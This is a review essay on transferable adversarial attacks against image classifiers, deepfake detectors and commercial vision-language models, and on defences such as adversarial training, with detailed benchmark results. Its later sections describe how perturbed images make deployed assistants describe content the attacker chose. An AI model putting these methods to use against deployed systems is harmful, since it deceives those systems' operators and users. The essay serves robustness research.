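The 50% also includes mistakes the detectors would have made without an attack, because Serrano and colleagues count every misclassified image. The undefended detectors had an average AUC of 95.4% on FaceForensics++ but only 79.8% on Celeb-DF. If the scores of real and fake images follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 79.8% misclassifies about 28% of images even at its best threshold. Such mistakes could then account for about half of the 53%.

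They don't explain as easily why hardening made things worse. Hardening raised the clean AUC on Celeb-DF to between 81.7% and 82.9%, so the detectors became slightly better at separating real from fake in unfamiliar videos. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports a similar benefit when the training recordings focus on individual birds and the test recordings capture whole soundscapes. A model can evidently improve on new data and still become easier to attack there. But the success rate depends on the detector's threshold, and AUC doesn't. If hardening shifted the scores on Celeb-DF relative to the threshold, the detectors could have made more mistakes even without an attack. Each detector's error rate on clean videos would show whether this happened.

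### Does variety in training help?

On FaceForensics++, adding more source architectures to adversarial training reduced the success rate of attacks from other architectures from 34.2% to 14.4% for PGD training, and from 20.1% to 6.2% for training on all three attacks. But the test attacks came from five ordinarily trained detectors, and the training attacks apparently came from the same five. A low success rate after training with several sources may therefore show only that a detector resists attacks from the models used to generate its training attacks.

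Serrano and colleagues also ran a harder test, an ablation in which they trained detectors on two attacks and tested them on the third. The table compares each left-out attack's success against undefended and hardened detectors.

| Left-out attack | FaceForensics++, same architecture | FaceForensics++, different architecture | Celeb-DF, same architecture | Celeb-DF, different architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
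| FPBA | 85.8% → 35.7% | 59.9% → 39.9% | 45.5% → 64.1% | 51.5% → 66.2% |
| FGSM | 71.7% → 29.7% | 56.5% → 38.9% | 48.4% → 55.5% | 49.2% → 56.5% |
| PGD | 99.6% → 29.7% | 89.8% → 39.5% | 65.1% → 68.1% | 66.7% → 72.9% |

On familiar data, training on a variety of attacks also protected the detectors against an attack left out of training. This protection did not carry over to the unfamiliar images in Celeb-DF, where the left-out attack succeeded more often against the adversarially trained detectors in all six comparisons. Detectors trained only on pixel attacks were especially exposed to FPBA, whose success rate rose by 15 to 19 points.

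### Why protection may stay with the training data

Serrano and colleagues suggest that the hardened detectors overfitted to the artefacts that attacks leave on FaceForensics++ images. They did not test this, but a simple example shows how it could happen. Suppose a detector measures two cues, $a$ and $b$, and calls an image fake if $a + b$ is positive. An attacker can lower $a$ by 3 and $b$ by 1. Because attacks on the training set mostly lower $a$, hardening leads the detector to ignore $a$ and use $2b$ instead.

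| Detector's score | Fake from the training set ($a=1$, $b=2$) | Fake from a new set ($a=4$, $b=0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| Original: $a+b$ | 3, falling to −1 under attack | 4.5, falling to 0.5 under attack |
| Hardened: $2b$ | 4, falling to 2 under attack | 1, falling to −1 under attack |

Both detectors recognise both fakes when there is no attack. Under attack, hardening lets the detector recognise the first fake but makes it miss the second, because the new forgery method leaves little of the cue that the hardened detector relies on.

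More generally, there is direct evidence that adversarial training protects best near its training images. In *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) used a network's internal features to measure how far each test image was from its five nearest training images. Attacks on adversarially trained models succeeded more often on images that were farther away.

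Zhang and colleagues then reduced the contrast of the handwritten digit images by a tenth, which turned the black background very dark grey. The hardened model classified 98.5% of the altered digits correctly, about the same as before. But white-box attacks now succeeded 82.5% of the time, up from 9.7%, even though the perturbation budget was also a tenth smaller. The same change to clothing pictures raised the success rate from 6.4% to 56%. Good accuracy on new data therefore doesn't show that the model's robustness has carried over.

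Usually, though, a shift in the data removes only part of a model's robustness. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 706 robust models on changed data, such as foggy or blurred pictures and newly collected photographs. Accuracy under white-box attack fell by 18 to 27 points on average, depending on the dataset and the norm of the budget. For the top CIFAR-10 model, it fell from 70.7% to 44.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.2% to 76.0%. An undefended network would keep almost no accuracy under such attacks, so most of the benefit remained. Models that were more robust on the original data also tended to be more robust on the changed data.

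Some data may also be harder to defend, regardless of what the model was trained on. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) altered datasets without changing what the pictures show, then trained and tested new models on each altered version. Even though the training and test data now matched, accuracy under attack varied between versions, while clean accuracy stayed stable. This effect could explain part of the difference between FaceForensics++ and Celeb-DF. Testing that would require adversarially training detectors on Celeb-DF as well and evaluating them on both datasets.

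These explanations apply even more strongly to MPA fine-tuning, because its stored samples come from one set of images and one model. However, the evidence is indirect, since neither DUMBer nor the deepfake study fine-tuned an already trained model.

Both studies also built every attack on source models with ordinary training. *Defense That Attacks* obtained stronger attacks from hardened sources, so an attacker using such a source might do more damage than either study measured, even where hardening the target seemed to work.

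## Benchmarks across many models

Researchers who propose a defence usually choose their own attacks, which makes results such as PubDef's and MAPE's hard to compare. A shared protocol fixes the source models, attacks, perturbation budget, test images and scoring, so most of the remaining differences in results come from the defences.

Researchers first built shared protocols to compare attacks. *BlackboxBench* (2023) implements 30 transfer attacks and 29 query attacks in one codebase. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-Based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li and colleagues, 2023) tested more than 30 methods on ten ImageNet models because earlier comparisons had been unfair. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues shows how misleading such comparisons can be. Under identical conditions, VMI-FGSM succeeded 52.7% of the time on average, while the later AI-FGTM succeeded only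 36.3% of the time. A defence tested only against AI-FGTM would therefore look stronger than it is.

### Old defences against new attacks

*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024; last revised February 2026) tests attacks on hardened models. It follows the protocol of RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks hardened models by their accuracy under AutoAttack with full access to the weights. The perturbation budget on ImageNet is 4/255, half the common 8/255, and the test uses 5,000 images. An attack succeeds if it changes the model's prediction, so an image that the model already gets wrong doesn't automatically count as a success.

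The first experiment tested 13 attacks on two ResNet-50 networks, one with ordinary training and one with standard adversarial training. Nine were pure transfer attacks, two only queried the target, and two were hybrids. All the source models had ordinary training. The table shows success rates on the ordinary network, then on the adversarially trained one.

| Attack | Budget 4/255 | Budget 16/255 |
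|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 57.8% → 1.5% | 88.8% → 10.5% |
| Translation-invariant | 43.6% → 2.3% | 83.5% → 15.6% |
| Admix (blends in other images) | 77.9% → 2.5% | 98.3% → 14.2% |
| LGV (attacks many retrained copies of the source) | 90.1% → 1.3% | 99.7% → 15.2% |
| BASES (hybrid, ten sources) | 81.1% → 2.8% | 99.6% → 13.8% |
| TREMBA (hybrid, four sources) | 89.6% → 3.6% | 99.8% → 32.7% |

(Another table in the paper gives 2.9% for LGV on the hardened network at the small budget, which makes no difference to the conclusion.)

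The hardened network dates from 2020 and ranked far below the top of the leaderboard, yet every transfer attack and hybrid in the table almost completely failed against it at the smaller budget, 4/255. Extra computation barely helped. At 16/255, five times as many steps raised the momentum attack's success rate from 10.5% to 12.7%. At 4/255, with four times the computation, BASES succeeded only 2.6% of the time and TREMBA 5.2%. Square, which needs no source model because it queries the target directly, had the highest success rate at 4/255, at 16%.

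These attackers prepared for the wrong kind of target, though, because they used only ordinary sources.

### White-box robustness as a guide

Djilani and colleagues tested whether the model with the best white-box score also gives the best protection against black-box attacks. They used nine hardened models from the leaderboard (their abstract counts eight defences). Three are ResNets with standard adversarial training. Four are larger networks, two convolutional ConvNeXts and two Swin transformers, that combine adversarial training with extensive pretraining and data augmentation. The table gives success rates for these seven at 4/255.

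| Target | AutoAttack, white-box | Momentum, transfer | LGV, transfer | Square, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.5% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 20.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.8% | 1.7% | 2.9% | 16.1% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.9% | 1.3% | 2.6% | 15.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 8.9% |
| Swin-B | 27.1% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 8.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 26.0% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 8.6% |
| Swin-L | 26.0% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 8.7% |

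Djilani and colleagues conclude that white-box robustness carries over to transfer attacks. It clearly does between the two groups, where the better-trained networks cut the success of every kind of attack by about half or more. Within a group, the white-box score is little help in predicting robustness to transfer. ResNet-18 is the easiest to fool directly, but the momentum attack fooled it slightly less often than ResNet-50. The difference is about 20 images, so I wouldn't read much into the order. The evidence compares a few ways of training rather than nine independent defences.

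The white-box score can be misleading, as it is for one of the remaining two models, which mixes the outputs of a hardened network and an ordinary one to recover clean accuracy. AutoAttack fooled this model 25.5% of the time, its lowest rate for any model in the table, but the momentum attack fooled it 2.0% of the time, its highest. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary network is responsible, as it probably shares weaknesses with the attacker's ordinary source models.

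They write that this pattern also holds at larger budgets, but their figures support only part of that. At 16/255, the momentum attack fooled the mixture 6.2% of the time, compared with 3.4% for Swin-L and 10% to 12.4% for the three ResNets. The mixture was still worse than the best hardened networks but now better than the older ones.

### A hundred attacks on five defences

RobustBlack covers mostly one kind of defence, adversarial training. Wang and colleagues tested more than 100 attacks against a wider range of defences, with a much larger perturbation budget of 16/255. They included an adversarially trained network, randomised smoothing, which classifies several noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, and three defences that clean the image before classification. HGD and NRP clean it with trained networks. DiffPure adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model, the type of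 model used in many image generators.

The table shows success rates for some of the untargeted attacks. All started from a ResNet-50.

| Attack | Adversarial training | Smoothing | HGD | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iterated attack | 39.7% | 26.2% | 5.9% | 42.3% | 8.7% |
| Momentum | 40.6% | 27.4% | 17.9% | 58.5% | 13.3% |
| BSR (shuffles and rotates blocks) | 44.8% | 33.2% | 84.7% | 76.3% | 32.4% |
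| MEF (seeks flat regions of the loss) | 47.6% | 41.2% | 86.7% | 81.6% | 44.3% |
| OPS (many transformations and random perturbations) | 60.9% | 69.4% | 98.1% | 92.5% | 88.9% |
| DRA (fine-tunes the source first) | 70.8% | 85.7% | 93.2% | 86.4% | 75.3% |

The ranking of the defences depends on the attack, so papers that each test only one attack could recommend different defences. HGD looks like the best choice against the plain iterated attack and adversarial training nearly the worst, but against OPS, adversarial training is the best and HGD the worst.

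The scoring also makes adversarial training look worse than it is, because it includes images the target would have got wrong anyway. Taking the plain iterated attack's 39.7% as a rough estimate of those mistakes, MEF added about 8 points, OPS about 21 and DRA about 31. Including those images also explains how a momentum attack can score 40.6% here but only 10.5% against a different hardened network in RobustBlack with the same budget.

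Apart from OPS and DRA, no untargeted attack had a success rate above 50.5% against adversarial training. Using more source models helped little against this defense. The momentum attack on one network succeeded 40.6% of the time, and a basic attack on four ordinary networks at once succeeded 43.4% of the time. Against HGD, the success rates of the same two attacks were 17.9% and 63.0%.

DRA fine-tunes the source model so that its gradients follow the distribution of real images more closely. It did best against the two defences where OPS was least successful. This may be because the fine-tuning makes the source more like a hardened network, but the benchmark doesn't test that explanation.

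Targeted attacks were much less successful. One of the strongest, L2T, produced the chosen label 80.5% of the time on the undefended VGG-16 and 86.8% on HGD, but at most 2.9% on the other four defences. Strangely, OPS has a 45.2% success rate against adversarial training but only 19.7% against VGG-16. Wang and colleagues don't explain why the attack would work so much better on a hardened network, and the OPS result doesn't fit their statement that all the targeted attacks in this group have limited effect on defences. I'd want someone to repeat the OPS measurement before relying on it.

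### Which sources, and what queries add

An attacker who combines several sources has to decide how much weight to give each one. For source models $f_1, \dots, f_m$ with weights $w_1, \dots, w_m$, the attack looks for

$$\delta(w) = \arg\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\, L\big(f_i(x+\delta),\, y\big).$$

The simplest choice is a plain average, with every weight equal to $1/m$. Attacks such as BASES instead submit the image to the target, use its output to adjust the weights, and try again. These attacks reportedly achieve high success rates after only a few queries.

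Brau, Pintor and colleagues (2025) argue in *TransferBench* that these reports come from overly favourable tests. They compared eight published attacks of this kind with simpler baselines in 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The settings included source models from the same family of architectures as the target, source models from different families, and hardened targets.

The attacks worked well when the source models were similar to the target, and much less well when they came from other families. Brau and colleagues conclude that model similarity, rather than the algorithm's design, explains most of the success reported in earlier papers. In their slides, they report that existing methods performed worse than the baselines in all scenarios, and they describe attacks on robust models as an open problem.

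More surprisingly, using queries to adjust the weights never beat the plain average. An attacker did better by leaving the weights alone and using queries only to check whether each attempt had worked. Part of the apparent benefit of refinement may therefore have come from making several attempts. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 83% of the time, even if the attacker learned nothing from the failures.

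A defender can hide confidence scores and return only labels, but an attacker who just wants to know whether an image fooled the model needs only the label. Limiting the number of attempts should protect against this attacker better than hiding the scores.

Queries may still help the attacker choose a source model. In *How to Choose your Best Allies for a Transferable Attack*, Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023) found that a transfer attack from a randomly chosen source can perform far worse than an ordinary black-box attack. Their method, FiT, uses a few preliminary queries to pick the best source from a collection. This finding is compatible with TransferBench, because choosing a source similar to the target is a different problem from tuning the weights of a poorly matched set of models.

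### Hardened models as sources

The surrogate's similarity to the target matters in training as well as architecture. In RobustBlack's third experiment, the attacker replaced an ordinary WideResNet-101-2 surrogate with a hardened network of the same architecture. This lowered attack success by 35 points on average against an ordinary ResNet-50, but raised it by about 6.4 points against hardened targets.

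BASES shows both effects. With hardened sources, its success on the ordinary target fell from 81.1% to 17.9%, while its success on the hardened Swin-L rose from 1.3% to 12.6%. In the 12.6% result, the attacker's collection included a hardened Swin-B, a smaller relative of the target trained in the same way by the same team. Even with that advantage, the attack succeeded only about half as often as AutoAttack with full access (26.0%).

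Djilani and colleagues also compared the gradients of source and target models on 1,000 images. The gradients of hardened targets were more similar to those of hardened sources than to those of ordinary sources, even when the architectures were very different. This would be expected if attacks transfer better between models with similar gradients.

LGV gained little from a hardened source because it retrains the source at a high learning rate before attacking, which erased the hardening. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of all ten retrained copies checked to 0%. Another attack, GHOST, uses slightly varied versions of the same source, and these kept an average accuracy of 51.5% under the same test.

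*Defense That Attacks*, from December 2025, reports a much larger effect. It covers 36 architectures, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. Testing all 72 models against one another would have taken too much computation, so the transfer experiment uses four small architectures as sources and eight larger ones as targets, again in both versions. The attack adds momentum to gradients averaged along a path from a black image to the real one. The table below shows average accuracy on 2,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 16/255. The first row is the targets' average clean accuracy.

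| Source of the attack | Ordinary targets | Hardened targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary models | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Hardened models | 26.6% | 13.2% |

The study's headline result is the 13.2%, which is easier to interpret alongside the first row. Attacks from hardened sources lowered accuracy by about 51 points on hardened targets and about 52 on ordinary ones, so the hardened targets ended up lower mainly because they started lower. They still lost more in relative terms, about 80% of their clean accuracy compared with 66%. The type of source made a much larger difference, as attacks from ordinary sources lowered the hardened targets' accuracy by only 16 points.

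Even here, a target had some protection if its architecture differed from the source's. Attacks from hardened convolutional sources reduced the accuracy of hardened convolutional targets to 9.0% on average, but left a hardened transformer at 19.3%. Attacks from a hardened transformer reduced the same transformer target's accuracy to 6.9%. Hardening a transformer therefore gives a defender some protection against an attacker who has only convolutional sources, but not against one who also has a hardened transformer.

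The study explains the effect by looking at which pixels the models rely on. For a picture of an ostrich, an adversarially trained DenseNet relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied more on feather texture and patches of background. If hardened models all learn to use the same visible parts of an object, an attack on those parts should work against many of them. This explanation is plausible, but a few pictures are not enough to establish it.

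### How robust should the source be?

Against ordinary targets, hardened source models did much worse than ordinary ones in RobustBlack but somewhat better in *Defense That Attacks*. An earlier experiment may explain the difference.

In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) used ResNet-50 source models trained against attacks of different strengths. They measured this strength, the robustness parameter, in the $\ell_2$ norm. A value of 0.1, spread evenly over an image with pixel values from 0 to 1, changes each value by less than a tenth of a grey level. The table shows how often targeted attacks with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 16/255 produced the chosen label on models without adversarial training.

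| Target | Ordinary source | Source with parameter 0.1 | Source with parameter 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| Vision transformer | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

Success against convolutional targets peaked at about 0.1 and then fell. Springer and colleagues suggest that a slightly robust source still uses many of the non-robust features that ordinary networks depend on, whereas a very robust source doesn't use them, so attacks made with it don't target them. Success against adversarially trained targets showed no such early peak and rose substantially as the source became more robust.

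That pattern could reconcile the two later studies. The four source models in *Defense That Attacks* were trained against a budget of only 2/255, and a 20-step attack at 4/255 reduced their accuracy to between 7% and 14%. RobustBlack's hardened source model was far more robust, so it may have lost more of the features it shared with ordinary targets.

I don't think this settles it. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2/255 allows a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length of about 3, well past the peak that Springer and colleagues found. The studies also used different attacks, budgets and goals. To settle it, someone would have to vary only the source's robustness and run untargeted attacks at both 4/255 and 16/255.

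### When a defender publishes a robust model

If attacks crafted on hardened models work better against other hardened models, a defender who publishes a hardened model may help attackers fool everyone else who has used the same defence. Djilani and colleagues checked the top 20 defences on RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard and found that none of their papers had examined this possibility.

Publishing a hardened model mainly harms other hardened models. In *Defense That Attacks*, switching from ordinary to hardened source models lowered the scores of ordinary targets by another 6 points and those of hardened targets by another 35.

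By the averages in *Defense That Attacks*, adversarial training would leave a defender worse off against an attacker who has both hardened and ordinary source models and uses whichever works better. A hardened target would keep 13.2% accuracy and an ordinary one 26.6%. But the attack's budget, 16/255, was eight times the one used in training. A white-box attack at 5/255 had already cut these hardened targets to about 10% accuracy on average, so there was no reason to expect them to withstand 16/255.

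Hardening clearly helped against perturbations of 4/255. In RobustBlack, BASES fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 81.1% of the time with its better set of source models, but the hardened Swin-L only 12.6% of the time. The targets also differ in size and architecture, so we can't attribute the whole gap to adversarial training. Still, a defender who expects small perturbations has good reason to harden a model even if attackers can download similar ones.

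Keeping a new hardened model private also offers limited protection, because attackers can already download strong ones from RobustBench or train their own. The 36 hardened models in *Defense That Attacks* used free adversarial training, which saves compute by updating the perturbation and the weights from the same gradient computation. Publishing another model adds the most risk when it closely resembles a model that someone relies on, as Swin-B resembles Swin-L. Publication also helps defenders, since PubDef needs public hardened models to train against.

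*Defense That Attacks* proposes that researchers measure how well adversarial examples crafted on a robust model transfer to other models, as well as how well the model itself resists attacks. This would take little extra effort. The model's creators could use it to attack a fixed set of ordinary and robust models and publish the results alongside its robustness score.

### Defences that no benchmark covers

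None of these benchmarks includes luring, feature randomisation or MPA fine-tuning. RobustBlack took its models from RobustBench and required them to be peer-reviewed and compatible with its attacks. Djilani and colleagues leave defences based on randomness or obfuscation to future work.

Adding these defences to the benchmarks would require new test conditions. The benchmarks' transfer attacks start from public models and so bypass a luring decoy. A fair test would let the attacker choose between a public model and the decoy. Testing feature randomisation would require an attacker who trains on their own feature subsets, and testing MPA fine-tuning would require control models given the same amount of extra training.

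A shared protocol also rules out attacks tailored to a single defence, which have broken many published methods. RobustBlack comes closest to this when it switches to hardened source models, but the attacker uses the same few sources against every hardened target. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, the attacker doesn't model DiffPure's cleaning step or the noise in randomised smoothing. Defences with an extra mechanism therefore get an easier test than plain adversarial training, which has none to work around.

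Nearly all the source and target models also share training data and classes, from either ImageNet or CIFAR-10. These benchmarks therefore can't measure how well a defence works when the attacker has collected different data or the images come from outside these datasets. They also leave out network traffic, where researchers have tested MPA fine-tuning and feature randomisation most directly.

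## Deployed systems and public backbones

In the benchmarks, researchers know which model they are attacking, but a company can hide its model's architecture, training data and weights. The case for replacing a convolutional target with an LSTM depends on attackers then preparing for the wrong architecture. Attacks on commercial services test how well such secrecy protects a model.

### Digit classifiers in the cloud

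Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attacked handwritten-digit classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google. They uploaded a standard training set to their own accounts, and each service trained a model automatically. The attack used only the labels the trained models returned.

The attackers trained a source model for each target on images that the target had labelled. Against MetaMind, they started with 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad and generated variations until they had 6,400 labelled images. The resulting source model classified only 67% of ordinary test digits correctly, but its adversarial examples fooled MetaMind's model 78.7% of the time. Starting with 150 digits from the standard test set instead raised the rate to 84.2%. Adversarial examples from source models trained with 800 queries fooled Amazon's model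 96.2% of the time and Google's 88.9%. With 2,000 better-chosen queries, the rate for Google rose to 97.7%.

Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was a logistic regression, so the architecture wasn't really secret. Papernot and colleagues never found out what model Google used, but their attack still worked. In a local test, adversarial examples from a source model with the target's architecture fooled the target 75.7% of the time, compared with 43% to 66% for eight other architectures. The mismatch helped the defender, but as the perturbations grew, the other architectures' success rates levelled off at 72% to 80%.

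The perturbations could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost ten times the common budget of 8/255. A black-and-white digit remains readable after such a change, but the success rates are weak evidence of how well subtle changes to photographs would work.

Papernot and colleagues also tried to harden the Google model. They couldn't generate new adversarial examples at every training step on the service, so they occasionally added large batches instead. The attack then fooled the model 100% of the time. A local network trained on fresh examples with a budget of 0.3 misclassified only 1.3% of transferred adversarial examples. The two models may have been different types, but the difference in results is consistent with the weakness of stored samples in MPA fine-tuning.

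*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that the Google service in this test trained models on the customer's data. Google trained its ready-made Cloud Vision service on large amounts of its own data, which an attacker can't see.

### An image-tagging service

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, attacked Clarifai, an existing image-labelling service. They knew neither its model nor its training data, and its labels differed from ImageNet's. They crafted 400 adversarial images on public ImageNet networks, without querying Clarifai to build a source model. They also submitted the 100 original photographs, which Clarifai labelled correctly.

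Half of the adversarial images were untargeted, and most of these fooled the service, though the paper gives no exact rate. The table shows the results for the targeted half.

| Source | Labels unrelated to the picture | Labels close to the chosen one |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 57% | 2% |
| Four networks together | 76% | 18% |

For example, when a photograph of a pug was altered to be classified as "sea lion", the service tagged it "sea seal" and "ocean". The researchers had to judge by eye whether such tags matched the target. The four networks' advantage may also come partly from larger perturbations, with a root-mean-square change of about 31 grey levels compared with 24 for VGG-16. Both are far more than a budget of 8/255 allows.

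### Commercial vision-language models

Recent tests target vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt and reply in text. The attacker usually picks a second image and alters the first so that the model describes it as if it were the second. Another language model then scores how similar the descriptions of the two images are, from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.3 is enough to count as a success.

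*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) introduced an attack that later studies have used for comparison. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, and Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, ran it on newer models alongside their own attacks. The table gives success rates at a perturbation budget of 16/255 for attacks that build each image without querying the target.

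| Model | Study | 2025 attack | Study's own newer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* | 95% | – |
| Gemini 2.0 | same | 78% | – |
| Claude 3.5 | same | 29% | – |
| GPT-5 | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | 96% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | same | 81% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | same | 9% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zhao and colleagues | 40% | 60% |
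| GPT-6.1 Sol | same | 40% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | same | 85% | 97% |

Newer models aren't consistently safer. The 2025 attack did much worse on the GPT-6 models than on GPT-5, but much better on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on Sonnet 4.6. The studies differ in their judges and other details, so the exact gaps are uncertain. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), which altered both images and text, found that small GPT-5 models resisted its attack better than small GPT-4.1 models.

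All these attacks used public source models, as PubDef's threat model assumes. Zhao and colleagues raised their success rates to 73% on GPT-6 Astra, 75% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 99% on Claude Sonnet 5.5 by adding two more public models to their sources. But they had chosen their original set of sources partly based on its results on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5. An attacker with no feedback from any commercial model might choose less effective sources.

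A score of 0.3 is a low threshold, but it seems to identify real successes. Three people who checked 300 replies for Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found success rates only one or two points lower than the automatic judge did. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, an older attack scored 0% to 3%, so the judge rarely counts a failed attack as a success.

The replies often contain only part of the chosen scene. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy raised the threshold to 0.8, the success rate of a version of the attack that also queries the target fell from 97% to 28% on GPT-5 and from 70% to 7% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Zhao and colleagues found that replies matched every keyword that people had assigned to the chosen picture 20% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 48% of the time on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

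Making a model give a wrong answer is easier than making it produce content the attacker has chosen. In *SGHA-Attack* (2026), 67% of the altered images fooled Claude 3.5, but only 26% made it produce the chosen content.

Attacks succeed much less often with smaller perturbations. With a budget of 8/255, the attack by Zhao and colleagues succeeded 44% to 51% of the time on three GPT-6 models, and with 4/255, no attack they tested succeeded more than 20% of the time on those models. For the version of their attack that queries the target, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report success rates of 26% on GPT-5, 11% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 4/255, and 82% on GPT-5 and 46% on Gemini at 8/255. Their results for these smaller budgets are hard to trust because the same five numbers appear in the 2025 paper for a different attack on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5, which is unlikely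 to be a coincidence.

Most of these rates also come from only 100 pairs of images. The 64% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 73%. Results on a live service can vary between runs. For what appears to be the same attack on GPT-6 Luna, Zhao and colleagues report 58%, 72% and 76% in different experiments.

Reasoning about the image didn't reliably prevent the attack. OpenAI's o3, an earlier model that can reason about images, sometimes detected suspicious artefacts but still described the content the attacker had chosen. The attack succeeded against it 98% of the time.

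Hiding the model was clearly not enough to protect it in these cases. But an outsider can't tell which defences a service runs, such as adversarial training or a filter that cleans images. The 2025 attack's 9% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 could reflect a deliberate defence, or an image encoder (the part that turns pictures into numbers) that happens to differ from the sources. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) attributes the difficulty of attacking commercial models to a larger gap between source and target, which nobody can measure without access to the target. The researchers submitted all the images themselves, so their results don't show how often anyone attempts such attacks outside research.

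### Products built on a public backbone

Secrecy protects even less if part of the product is public. Training an image model from scratch takes a lot of data and computation, so many developers download a backbone, a network that someone else has already trained to turn images into useful features. They add new final layers and train them for their own task. They may fine-tune the backbone as well or leave it frozen. The finished model is

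$$f(x) = h\big(B(x)\big),$$

where $B$ is the backbone and $h$ the new layers. A company can keep $h$ secret, but if it leaves $B$ frozen, anyone can download that part. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a cat until $B$ produces almost the same features as for a picture of a dog. The new layers see only those features, so they will normally label the cat as a dog, and the attacker doesn't need to know anything about $h$. Fine-tuning changes $B$, so the attacker then has only an approximate copy.

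Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, measured how much of this weakness remains after fine-tuning. They trained a source model on 60,000 handwritten digits and a target model on 74 digits from a different collection. They then transferred one-step attacks to the target, using only digits it had classified correctly. The attacks had a perturbation budget of 0.125 on pixel values from −1 to 1.

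| Target's starting weights | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Random | above 80% |
| A third network, from which the source also started | 70.6% |
| The source itself | 17.5% |

The fine-tuned target kept most of its source's weaknesses, perhaps partly because 74 images weren't enough to change it much. A defender who relies on a one-step white-box attack to test the model could easily miss this. In the 74-image experiment, that attack did less damage to the fine-tuned target than the attack from the source did, so it was too weak to show how vulnerable the model was. On another pair of digit datasets, fine-tuning raised accuracy under a one-step white-box attack from 50.9% to 85.0%, which makes the fine-tuned model look safer.

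Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, studied the same problem on a much larger scale. They trained 352 models from 21 public backbones on four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and collections of pet and flower photographs. They added one or three new layers to each backbone, then trained either the whole network or only the new layers. In about 20,000 comparisons, they attacked each model with adversarial examples made on other models with the same backbone, and measured how far these transfer attacks fell short of a white-box attack.

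Transfer attacks weakened most when the attacker did not know whether the defender had trained the whole network or only the new layers. Not knowing the dataset had a smaller effect, and not knowing the number of new layers had the smallest. The attacks were nearly as effective as white-box attacks when the backbone stayed frozen. They were much less effective when the defender trained the whole network, and the attacker's other knowledge then made little difference.

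Arakelyan and colleagues also tested an attack that uses only the backbone and pushes the image's features away from their original values:

$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\; 1 - \cos\big(B(x),\, B(x+\delta)\big).$$

An attack using only the backbone beat almost all the attacks from fine-tuned source models. In a separate experiment with one ResNet-50 backbone, it did about as well as attacks from models that matched the target in everything except batch size and final weights. Arakelyan and colleagues conclude that having the backbone is as useful as knowing everything about the target except its weights. But those models were built on the same backbone, so the experiment shows only that the other details add little once an attacker has the backbone.

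The study also reports that its backbone attack beats a strong query attack, but it allowed the query attack only 10 queries per image. The transfer rates include mistakes that the targets would have made anyway, which probably inflates the rates for weak backbones. Every source shared the target's backbone, so the study can't show how much of the transfer came from sharing it. Zhang, Song and colleagues provide that comparison with a randomly initialised target, though only for small networks and simple images.

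Shared components may also explain some of the results on vision-language models. LLaVA-1.5 contains a public CLIP image encoder, which Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy used as one of their source models. Their attack fooled the model 81% of the time, the highest rate among the five open models they tested. But it succeeded even more often on GPT-5, whose image encoder OpenAI hasn't described, so a known shared encoder can't be the whole explanation.

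A company that uses a public backbone can fine-tune the whole network so that the attacker's copy matches it less closely. It could also generate attacks on the original backbone and include them in training, much as PubDef does with public classifiers. Neither backbone study tested this, and a fair test would also need attacks from other models that started from the same backbone.
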